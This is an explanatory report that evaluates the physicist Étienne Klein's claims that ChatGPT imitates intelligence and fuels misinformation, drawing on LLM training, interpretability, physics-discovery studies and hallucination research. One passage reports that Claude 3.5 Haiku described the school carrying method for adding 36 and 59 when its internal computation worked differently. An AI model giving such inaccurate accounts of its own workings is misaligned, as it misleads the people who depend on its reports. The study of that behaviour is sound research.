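# Étienne Klein on ChatGPT and large language models

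## Who is Étienne Klein, and where has he spoken about ChatGPT?

Étienne Klein, born in Paris in 1958, is a French physicist, philosopher of science, essayist and broadcaster who made his career at the French atomic energy commission (CEA). He is best known in France for his books of popular science, about thirty in all, and for *La Conversation scientifique*, a weekly programme on the public radio station France Culture. He has also commented on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and on generative AI more widely. Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of human-made examples to produce new text, images or sound.

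AI is not Klein's field. The French telecom company Orange introduced him as a "self-confessed non-expert" in its interview with him on the subject, *Will AI enhance or distort our ‘vie de l’esprit’?* (2024). His remarks carry weight because French media have long turned to him to explain science and a large audience trusted him to do it.

### Career and standing

Klein studied engineering at the École Centrale Paris and took a postgraduate diploma in theoretical physics in 1982. He worked on a way to separate isotopes with lasers, on a particle accelerator with superconducting cavities, and on the design of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. From 1997 to 2005 he was deputy to the CEA's director for the sciences of matter, according to Puremédias' *Étienne Klein (France Culture) perd son doctorat* (2026). In 1999, at 41, he defended a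 doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science at what is now Université Paris Cité. He came to specialise in how physics treats time.

In 2007 he set up LARSIM, a CEA laboratory at Saclay, near Paris, for research on the sciences of matter. His speaker's biography, Normandie pour la Paix's *Etienne Klein*, calls him its founder; the journalist Thibaut Schepman (2026), in *Étienne Klein*, calls him a co-founder. The CEA also made him a *directeur de recherche*, a senior grade for researchers. The title does not mean that he ran the organisation's research, although English-language biographies often give that impression (Orange's page calls him "Director at the CEA"). Puremédias dates the promotion to 2009. The writer Chen Xiaomei (陈, 2026) dates it to 2006 in *博士论文2/3页面涉抄袭，著名物理学家被撤销学位，学术生涯彻底断送*, a long Chinese-language account of his career.

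Klein's books deal with quantum physics, time, the nature of matter and the lives of physicists. The one closest to his later comments on ChatGPT is *Le goût du vrai* ("The taste for truth", 2020), a short essay from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic on how the public relates to scientific truth. He presented 565 episodes of the radio programme *La Conversation scientifique* between 2014 and 2026, by 陈's count. *L'université Paris Cité retire le doctorat du physicien Etienne Klein* (2026), from the public broadcaster franceinfo, attributes his place in the media to his ability to popularise science.

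Stéphanie Ruphy, professor of philosophy of science at the École Normale Supérieure, said in Times Higher Education's *Calls for more transparency after French plagiarism scandal* (2026) that Klein is neither active in the philosophy of science nor recognised as a peer by those who work in it. She also blamed the media for amplifying his authority. She was speaking in the middle of the scandal, but people in a research field can fairly easily judge whether someone takes part in it. Neither Klein's physics nor his philosophy makes him an authority on language models, so he speaks about AI as an educated generalist, and his claims need checking on their merits.

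Klein has played on the trust that people place in famous scientists. In the summer of 2022 he posted a photograph on Twitter and said it was a James Webb Space Telescope image of Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun. Many users believed him. Days later he admitted that it was a slice of chorizo, apologised, and explained that he had wanted to warn people against arguments from authority and the instant appeal of some pictures. Schepman points out that another astrophysicist had made the same joke first.

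### Which posts he still holds

Most biographies of Klein predate the summer of 2026 and are now wrong on several points. A typical example, Les Rencontres Économiques' conference biography *Etienne KLEIN*, lists a doctorate, a post as research director at the CEA, the headship of LARSIM, a teaching post at the engineering school CentraleSupélec and a programme on France Culture.

Université Paris Cité withdrew Klein's doctorate in June 2026, after an inquiry into plagiarism in his thesis. France Culture's management then announced on 19 June that it would not renew his programme for the following season, as Satellifacts' *France Culture : « La Conversation scientifique » d’Etienne Klein n’est pas reconduite* (2026) reported the same day. On 2 July, the investigative site Arrêt sur images reported that the CEA had taken away his title of research director. A CEA spokesperson confirmed this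 to the journal *Science*, according to 陈, but would not give details, citing the organisation's duty of confidentiality towards its employees. It is therefore unclear from the spokesperson's answer whether he still heads LARSIM.

Klein also used to chair the board of the IHEST, a public institute that brings researchers and decision-makers together. He lost that position in 2017 after an inquiry into plagiarism in his popular books, so a biography that still lists him as chair is nearly a decade out of date.

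Klein's seat on the scientific council of the OPECST, the office that advises the French parliament on science and technology, was in dispute when last reported. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of parliament who belongs to the office, asked it in writing to remove Klein, but it had not formally replied by 24 June 2026, according to Times Higher Education. In early August, *27年前的博士论文存在抄袭，明星学者被高校撤销学位* (李 and 王, 2026) still listed him as a member of the council and of the Académie des technologies, the French academy of engineering and technology. This seems to have come from existing biographies, so it is weak evidence that he kept either position through the summer. The safest description of him at the end of 2026 is physicist, essayist and former France Culture presenter.

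### His interventions on AI and ChatGPT

Four interventions make up the main record:

- **24 January 2024.** Video interview of about twenty minutes for Orange, on how AI compares with human intelligence and which decisions society should hand over to it.
- **4 April 2025.** Interview on the commercial station Radio Classique, on time, physics and AI, around his new book *Transports physiques*. An automatic summary of the recording is available as Video Highlight's *Intelligence artificielle : «L'IA n'est pas intelligente, elle mime l'intelligence»*.
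- **12 June 2026.** Four-page written statement on social media, answering the findings of plagiarism. Its title translates as "Quotation marks, rewriting and ChatGPT".
- **Original date unknown.** Video titled "À l'ère de l'IA, comment penser ?" ("How should we think in the age of AI?"). A user reposted it on 20 June 2026, as AgoraVox's *Etienne Klein* (2026).

Nothing in the list dates from 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known. No press, radio or television interview from that year has turned up, nor has an episode of his own programme on AI. He may still have spoken about it then. His weekly science programme has 565 episodes and very probably covered the subject at some point, and he was also writing press columns. But the dated record starts almost fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what he thought at first.

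The four items also differ a good deal in quality. The June 2026 statement is the only one Klein wrote himself, so it is the best evidence of his wording. But it is about his thesis, and he mentions ChatGPT as part of his defence.

The Orange interview is the fullest treatment of AI. The company divides the video into four chapters: AI as a machine that mimics human intelligence, the difference between innovation and progress, the need to understand science and technology in order to give them a purpose, and what separates a machine from a human being. The accompanying page quotes only one sentence from Klein, in which he says that a democratic society should be able to discuss what relationship it wants with new technologies. The rest is Orange's paraphrase. The page takes a balanced position that suits a company with a commercial interest in AI, namely that AI is "here to stay" and can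 bring real progress with proper supervision and regulation. Klein may well agree, but a reader can't tell from the page which opinions are his and which are Orange's.

The title of Radio Classique's interview credits Klein with the view that AI mimics intelligence without being intelligent, his best-known claim on the subject. For the rest of the conversation, Video Highlight offers only a machine-made digest with several errors. It renders "L'IA", French for "AI", as the name "Lia", and Klein's own name as "Étienne Clin". It attributes a 1943 remark about technology and lies to "Alexandre Quiret", who is almost certainly the philosopher Alexandre Koyré, who published an essay on lying that year. The digest also confuses Klein with the interviewer. At one point "the speaker" refers to Étienne Klein's poetic descriptions of the Earth, which must be the interviewer talking. The digest is a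 fair guide to the interview's topics, but it isn't reliable enough to quote Klein from, and any particular opinion in it could be the host's.

A user reposted the video on 20 June 2026, eight days after the statement. Without the original date or the name of the host, we cannot tell whether the video came before or after the Radio Classique interview, or which generation of AI systems Klein had in mind.

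Even a good recording of Klein can show only what he said and endorsed on a given day, not that he was the first to put it that way. Schepman describes a 2017 lecture at the French national library in which Klein told his audience that he was trying to use fairly neutral terms. The remark sounds spontaneous, but that sentence and the paragraphs around it come word for word from a book by the astrophysicist Marc Lachièze-Rey.

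### How a large language model works

Klein's claims about ChatGPT concern a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters such as a short word or a piece of a longer one. The version of ChatGPT that Thomas Schiex, a French AI researcher, described in a slide presentation had a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. Given any text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" 60%, "table" 10% and "roof" 0.1% (illustrative figures).

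These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. As the computer scientist François Fleuret explained in Nota (2023), the programmers start from random values and change them little by little until the program works. At each step of training, the model is given a passage written by a person and predicts a token that is already known. The usual penalty for a bad prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the passage continued with "stove", the penalty in the example is about 0.5; if it continued with "roof", it is about 6.9. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a huge number of passages. Nobody chooses the final values by hand, so Fleuret concluded that people do not know how the program does what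 it does. Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside these models, but most of it remains unexplained.

To write, the model uses the same operation in a loop. It computes the probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is thus the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

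P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers, as Fleuret noted. In this report, "next-word prediction" refers to the whole procedure, though strictly speaking the program predicts tokens.

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with five more. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding helpful or correct answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model is then adjusted to produce answers that score well. ChatGPT was trained this way from its launch. Another method sets problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and rewards the model for getting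 them right. OpenAI brought this method to ChatGPT's users on a large scale in September 2024, with models that write out long working before they answer. Klein's interview with Orange took place eight months before that and his interview on Radio Classique seven months after, so the two interviews concern rather different systems.

Further training changes which tokens are probable and why, but the models still produce text token by token. In 2023 the physicist Patrick Flandrin, a former president of the French Academy of Sciences, cautioned in L'Humanité Magazine that ChatGPT is not designed to give an answer that is necessarily right. Training that rewards correct answers has made them much more likely in areas where a computer can check them, but it does not guarantee them.

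## Is Klein right that ChatGPT imitates intelligence without understanding?

Klein claims that AI imitates intelligence without being intelligent. He is largely right about how developers first train language models. As a prediction about what the models can do, his claim has failed in mathematics but holds up better in physics. If the claim is about inner experience, current experiments cannot decide it.

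### What he claims and what he concedes

Klein says in both of his interviews on AI that ChatGPT imitates intelligence without understanding. The 2024 video for Orange opens with this claim, and it is the title of the 2025 interview on Radio Classique.

According to Video Highlight's machine-made digest, Klein conceded on the radio that AI, which first looked like a tool for managing data, went on to do far more, and that talking to ChatGPT feels like talking to an intelligent being. He also mentioned the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won for work on artificial neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. So he accepts that these systems are powerful and that physicists have good uses for them. But he denies that seeming intelligent shows they are intelligent, so an impressive conversation with ChatGPT can't refute him.

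### The argument from Galileo

The radio interview also contained the nearest thing to an argument for the claim, a comparison between AI and the physics of the seventeenth century. In the digest the comparison ends on an open question, whether AI could surpass traditional physics by analysing vast amounts of data, and it may have been the host who asked it. The last two steps below are therefore a reconstruction:

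1. Modern physics began with very few data.
2. Galileo held that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum, although he had no vacuum to observe.
3. Everyday experience contradicts this law, since a stone lands before a feather.
4. A system that learns from data picks up the regularities in those data.
5. Such a system, given every fall that anyone had recorded by 1600, would have learned that heavy things fall faster, and more data of the same kind would only have confirmed the error.

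Galileo's principle of inertia, which also came up in the interview, has the same structure. A body with no force acting on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, yet a cyclist who stops pedalling soon comes to a halt.

Galileo's best-known example of reasoning beyond appearances is a thought experiment he published in 1638. It assumes that heavier bodies fall faster, as they appear to, so that a large stone falls with a speed of 8 and a small one with a speed of 4. If the two are tied together, the small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. These conclusions contradict each other, so the assumption must be false.

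The argument generalizes. Let v(w) be the speed of a falling body of weight w, and suppose that two bodies tied together fall at a speed somewhere between their separate speeds. Two bodies of equal weight fall at the same speed, so the tied pair also falls at that speed, and v(2w) = v(w). Adding a third gives v(3w) = v(w), and so on for any number of pieces, so the speed doesn't depend on weight.

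Anyone can follow this argument without dropping a stone, but it is not pure logic. It assumes that speed depends only on weight, which is false in air, and that two bodies tied together count as one heavier body. Galileo also had a little data and a good idea of what to ignore in it. He timed balls rolling down sloping planes, and he argued that differences in speed shrink as the surrounding medium gets thinner, from water to air, and would vanish without any medium.

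The physicist Hubert Krivine, in *Galilée contre GPT-3 ?*, made much the same case against GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He lists "heavier bodies fall faster" among the errors that scholars reached by induction, or generalising from repeated observations, and he regards modern AI as a return to that method. He argues that theory often has to come before the data, as when physicists detected gravitational waves only because Einstein's theory had predicted them. GPT-3 had only texts to learn from, and Krivine recalls that Galileo mocked people who looked for truth by comparing texts instead of studying nature.

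Step 4 is the crucial step. A model can learn from data without copying the most common pattern in them. The texts used to train a language model include bad generalisations about falling stones, but also Galileo's argument and many other examples of people reasoning to conclusions that contradict appearances. A model might learn to reason in that way too, though experiments are needed to establish whether any model has.

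### Three things "imitate" can mean

The word "imitate" can cover three different claims, one of which is about training. A language model starts by learning to reproduce text that people wrote, so the training procedure alone shows that it imitates in the plainest sense. But imitation doesn't describe all of the training, because later stages reward correct answers, including answers that no person has written down.

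Klein could also mean that an imitator can only rearrange what it has seen, and so will fail when a task requires something new. This is a claim about performance, so the relevant evidence is how models do on unsolved problems and in unfamiliar settings.

Or he could be claiming that ChatGPT means nothing by its words and experiences nothing. Researchers can partly test the claim about meaning by checking whether a model has internal states that represent things in the world and whether it uses them. They have no comparable test for experience.

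*IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2025) distinguishes a synthetic version of a natural substance, which has the same composition as the original, from an ersatz, which only keeps some of its useful properties. The founders of AI hoped for synthetic intelligence, but the first researchers soon saw how hard that would be and settled for an ersatz, setting aside consciousness, understanding and emotion. Klein's claim fits this history well. But an ersatz can outdo the original, as chess programs do, so calling ChatGPT an ersatz tells us little about its limits. Andler and Khamassi also point out that there is no agreed definition of intelligence, and without one "AI is not intelligent" can't be checked as it stands.

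### A proof against expert opinion

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts came to agree.

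In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

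*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, contains a simplified proof and their reflections. According to the paper, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the presentation with the help of another AI tool.

It is hard to see how a system that only rearranges its training data could do this. The case even resembles Galileo's. Nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's grid for eighty years, which suggested that he was right, but the model proved him wrong. But mathematics requires no observation of nature, so the proof doesn't show whether a model would have found the law of falling bodies.

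The nine disagree about how much insight the proof took. Arul Shankar credits current models with original and ingenious ideas. Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, without "deep insight". He did not claim that this had happened. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing degree. The list is short, although Gowers admits that the first hint had never occurred to him.

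Thomas Bloom attributes the success to great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. A person would have had to spend a lot of time trying to disprove something that Erdős believed, persist with an unpromising generalisation, and know the relevant area of number theory. Bloom also notes that the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools and that people improved it significantly.

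This picture of a tireless and very well-read searcher could lend Klein's view some support. But much of human mathematics also consists of trying known ideas in new places. Gowers expects any remaining human advantage to be one of degree, and he bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

### What researchers find inside the models

A proof doesn't show how the model produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

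In their most striking case, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A model that chose each word without regard to later ones would select a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" just before the final line of 25 other poems, and the model ended that line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

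The researchers found something similar when they tested the model on facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The answer would not have changed this way if the model had only been repeating a memorised phrase. The intermediate step helped produce the answer, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

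François Fleuret, the computer scientist who explained ChatGPT's workings in Nota, wrote in the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* in January 2023 that ChatGPT has no plan when it writes. By June he had withdrawn the claim, after his own experiments indicated that such a program anticipates later words while it computes the next one. Maar, Paperno and colleagues have since used much simpler methods to look for planning in many models, in *What's the plan?* (2026). They too could change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering the model's internal state in advance.

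This work shows that next-word prediction, the model's basic operation, is compatible with planning several words ahead. How often models plan is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One of their findings supports Klein's view. The model did calculate the sum of 36 and 59, estimating it along one path and working out the last digit along another, then combining the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it imitated how people explain addition, describing the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

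### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best experimental support for Klein comes from his own field, physics. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

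The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, only on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means predictions match the true values exactly). The researchers then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the rest. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had already learned the law should have needed few examples.

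The transformer did badly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula matching its answers on five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The transformer seems to have learned a patchwork of rules that worked for orbits and little else.

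A smaller test covered OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are general-purpose models. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces without being told the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

In a direct follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

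With a hundred past positions to draw on, the new model became a Kepler. Its internal states encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The researchers then let it see only the last two positions, and the force appeared with an R² of about 0.999. The mathematics of motion makes this plausible. Over a short time step Δt,

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ(Δt)²

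where *r* is the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long track, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force.

This weakens the case for Klein but doesn't refute it. A transformer can represent Newton's force, so the original failure did not come from next-step prediction itself. But the researchers already knew Newton's mechanics when they chose two positions, and they knew what to look for inside the network. The network never produced an equation. The Keplerian version also made the more accurate long-range predictions. Klein could agree with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

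### Looking for laws in an unfamiliar world

Researchers can no longer test whether a leading language model could discover Galileo's law, because the law is in its training texts, but they can change the physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can find the laws of simulated worlds with features such as hidden kinds of particle and extra dimensions. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models, one at a time, in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned.

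The models could push, throw and hold objects, and build instruments. Of the 15 rooms, one had ordinary physics and the other 14 each had a single altered law, such as heavier bodies falling more slowly. To score a discovery, a model had to state the law correctly, including the conditions under which it applies, and support it with its own experiments. Another AI model judged the reports.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, while the other 11 models made none. Its reports were nearly always well supported (97.6%) but usually left the law incomplete. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the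 model tended to stop after about 40.

In one room, a steady force drives a red ball north, but any push or throw suspends that force for a while. GPT-6-Astra observed the ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned experiment, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its plan.

Klein's doubt about AI and discovery looks reasonable here. Most of these models know a great deal of physics, yet they failed to investigate an oddity in front of them or investigated it without working out the rule. But the best one sometimes found a law it could not have copied from a textbook. Yang and colleagues didn't test people in the rooms, so we don't know how well they would do. The test also differs importantly from Galileo's situation, since he had to look past what he saw to reach a simple law, while these models had to trust what they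 saw over the laws they had learned.

### Can Klein say that performance does not settle understanding?

Klein could reply to the Erdős result that good performance doesn't prove understanding. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any of us, but nobody thinks it understands numbers. The orbit model is a stronger example, since it predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly but couldn't work out the forces acting on them.

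The reply is fair, but it weakens Klein's case. If no success can count as evidence of understanding, then no failure can count as evidence against it, and Klein loses the argument from Galileo, which relies on something a data-driven system supposedly could not do. The imitation claim would also be equally true of a chatbot that fails at school algebra and one that settles famous conjectures, so it could not help anyone predict what a machine can do or decide which tasks to give it.

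A further difficulty for Klein is that we credit other people, including Galileo, with understanding largely because of what they say and do. Klein could answer that people have bodies and live in society, as Krivine does when he ties the brain's ability to produce theories to its body and its constant contact with other people. That may be right, but the claim would then be about what AI is made of rather than what it does, and Klein would need an argument that only a living body can understand.

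Klein would do better to adopt a test like that of Vafa and colleagues, in which a model understands how a domain works if what it learned from one task carries over to others. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and can be measured. The orbit model had very little of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had some, since the features it used to add 36 and 59 also helped it complete tables and work out the dates of journal volumes. By this definition, Klein's "not intelligent" is too sweeping for the best models of 2026, but he could still say with good evidence that their grasp of an unfamiliar physical world is patchy.

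## Does fluent AI text make it harder to tell true from false?

Klein worries that AI will make it harder for people to tell true statements from false ones. This worry grew out of an argument about science and public opinion that he was making before ChatGPT existed. Language models produce convincing falsehoods, but some do so far more readily than others, and researchers still know little about how such text affects people's beliefs.

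### Science as one more opinion

In *Le goût du vrai*, Klein discussed a newspaper poll from April 2020 that asked people in France whether a drug worked against the coronavirus. Nobody knew, because no trial had finished, yet 59% said yes, 20% said no and only 21% said they didn't know. Klein blamed four habits: believing what pleases us, deferring to authority, speaking confidently about subjects we don't know, and trusting intuition where science contradicts it.

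He took the argument further in a lecture at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, *La vulgarisation scientifique est-elle un échec ?* (2021). He feared that quarrels between experts in the media had convinced part of the public that science is a clash of opinions that never converge. He therefore distinguished science, the results that have survived testing, from research, which deals with questions nobody can answer yet. Doubt belongs to research, and people who confuse the two will conclude that nothing is settled. He added that digital technologies deliver knowledge, beliefs, comments and lies through the same channels, where people struggle to tell them apart.

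ChatGPT adds another kind of text to those channels, and its errors read as smoothly as its correct answers. By January 2024, Klein was asking, in Orange's paraphrase, how to ensure that AI lets everyone tell true from false.

### Liars and people who don't check

According to Video Highlight's digest of his April 2025 Radio Classique interview, Klein said that people around the world now feel free to determine their own truths, then cited a 1943 remark that technology has served to spread lies. The remark matches a sentence in Koyré's *Réflexions sur le mensonge* (1943), an essay on totalitarian propaganda that lists the newspaper and the radio among the tools of the modern lie.

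Klein also distinguished the traditional liar, who knows he is deceiving, from modern misinformation, which people spread without discernment. Koyré had rejected a related idea, that totalitarian regimes were beyond truth and lying altogether, which some observers concluded from those regimes' doctrines denying objective truth. He replied that the difference between truth and lies still held inside the regimes, which were founded on the primacy of the lie. His reply doesn't refute Klein, who seems to have in mind ordinary people passing on claims they never checked, not rulers with a strategy.

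Another of Koyré's observations no longer holds. He thought that mass-produced lies had to be crude, and that the propagandists of his day despised even plausibility. A language model can produce thousands of measured, well-written falsehoods at very little cost.

Klein also said on the radio that our brains may prefer the false. He had made this point more fully in a September 2024 talk to the French Academy of Technologies, *La technologie éloigne-t-elle de la culture scientifique ?* (2025), whose transcript he approved. He said there that overloaded brains tend to accept what seems plausible and what they would like to be true. ChatGPT's fluency mostly matters for the first tendency. Because a wrong treaty date looks exactly like a right one, readers may accept it even though they have no wish for it to be true.

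He also claimed that false messages multiply on social networks while the true one stands alone. There is good evidence that falsehoods spread better. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found in *The spread of true and false news online* that Twitter users were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones, though people don't necessarily believe what they share.

### Did Klein represent the Academy's report fairly?

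Klein also cited a report by the Academy of Technologies on generative AI and false information, almost certainly Curien, Biernat and colleagues' *IA générative & mésinformation* (2025). The academy presented it to the public in February 2025, two months before the interview. Klein is a member of the academy, which approved the report. The title page also lists him among the contributors, and he was one of the three main reviewers.

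Curien and colleagues reach five main conclusions:

- False news is ancient, but digital platforms amplify it, because false messages attract more attention and the platforms earn their money from attention. A massive invasion of falsehood has not yet happened.
- Generative AI is a potential source of false information by construction, whatever its makers intend, because language models aim at plausible sentences.
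- Researchers don't yet know how far exposure to false information changes what people think and do. Traditional media and politicians spread it too.
- AI also helps to detect fake accounts and synthetic content, although public funding for such tools is small.
- Europe is ahead of other regions in regulating online disinformation.

They add six proposals. One would create an observatory to test the hidden "editorial lines" of popular language models, and another would make large platforms show how likely a viral post is to be machine-generated.

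According to the digest, Klein says that generative AI may favour false information over true because of algorithmic biases. This conflates two separate problems. Curien and colleagues say the algorithms that favour falsehood are the ones that rank posts on social networks. The biases they find in language models concern race, gender, religion and politics, among other things, and don't amount to a preference for falsehood. We can't tell whether Klein or the summarising software conflated the two.

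The digest also leaves out the report's caution about effects. Curien and colleagues cite a French study in which participants spent only 0.16% of their time online on unreliable news sources, and a 2023 experiment in which Facebook users saw much less content that agreed with them for three months, with no measurable change in their convictions. They don't find these results reassuring, because small doses could have large effects and the experiment took place around an election, when opinions may be unusually fixed. But they decline to draw a firm conclusion.

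The report can't serve as independent support for Klein's view of the brain, because it repeats almost unchanged a sentence from his 2021 lecture, that brains would rather call the ideas they like true than like the ideas that are true. The report's next paragraph calls this a "conjecture" that needs rigorous study. Elsewhere, Curien and colleagues call it a well-verified empirical law that refuting a falsehood takes ten times the effort of producing it, but they cite only a 2013 tweet.

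Klein therefore described the report's general direction fairly, but the surviving version is unclear about the causes the report gives and leaves out the report's doubts about the consequences.

The Académie des technologies (2026) has since put more weight on how false information circulates. In a statement of 12 June 2026, it said the main challenge was to keep control of the mechanisms that spread information, not to slow or stop AI.

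### How a probable word becomes a false statement

A model can produce a falsehood without any intention to deceive. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". (For simplicity, each name counts as one token.) If the program draws at random according to these probabilities, three users in ten will read that the capital is Sydney, in a sentence as grammatical and confident as the correct one. The model may then build on the error, for example by adding that parliament sits near the harbour.

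Developers can change the odds with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature favours the front-runner and a high one helps the outsiders. (Curien and colleagues describe temperature as a minimum probability below which the program refuses a word, but that is a different setting.)

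| Invented case | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| After further training | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| With an accurate page to consult | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Randomness isn't the root of the problem. Always choosing the likeliest word would give "Canberra" every time, but it would consistently give the wrong answer if the training texts had left "Sydney" with a probability of 0.6.

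Further training changes the probabilities themselves. The fourth row assumes that rewarding correct answers has multiplied the weight of "Canberra" by ten relative to its rivals, which gives it a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.94. In the last row, the program first fetches a document and adds it to the text that the model is continuing. Because the document contains the word "Canberra", the model is far more likely to continue with it. An inaccurate document, such as a carelessly written travel page, could instead make "Sydney" more likely.

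### Lying, "bullshit" and guessing

The model in the example wasn't lying, since a liar has to believe that the truth is something else. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) also reject the usual word, "hallucination". They object, as the Canadian news site Pieuvre explained, that the word suggests an intelligence that perceives reality in its own way. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth.

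Hicks and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "bullshit" from a strong one. Text is bullshit in the weak sense if its producer has no concern for truth, and they hold that ChatGPT clearly meets this condition. The strong sense also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. It is less clear whether ChatGPT meets that condition, and Hicks and colleagues are not confident that chatbots have intentions at all.

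This is close to the distinction Klein made on the radio, but he was talking about people. Someone who repeats a rumour because he sincerely believes it may be careless, but he still cares about the truth. Klein's category seems to include him, but Frankfurt's doesn't. Because a statement can be both bullshit and true, the word "bullshit" fits "Canberra" as well as "Sydney" and can't explain why a model gets one question right and another wrong.

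In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of training. During the first, the model learns patterns, but some facts follow none. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the texts contain no errors.

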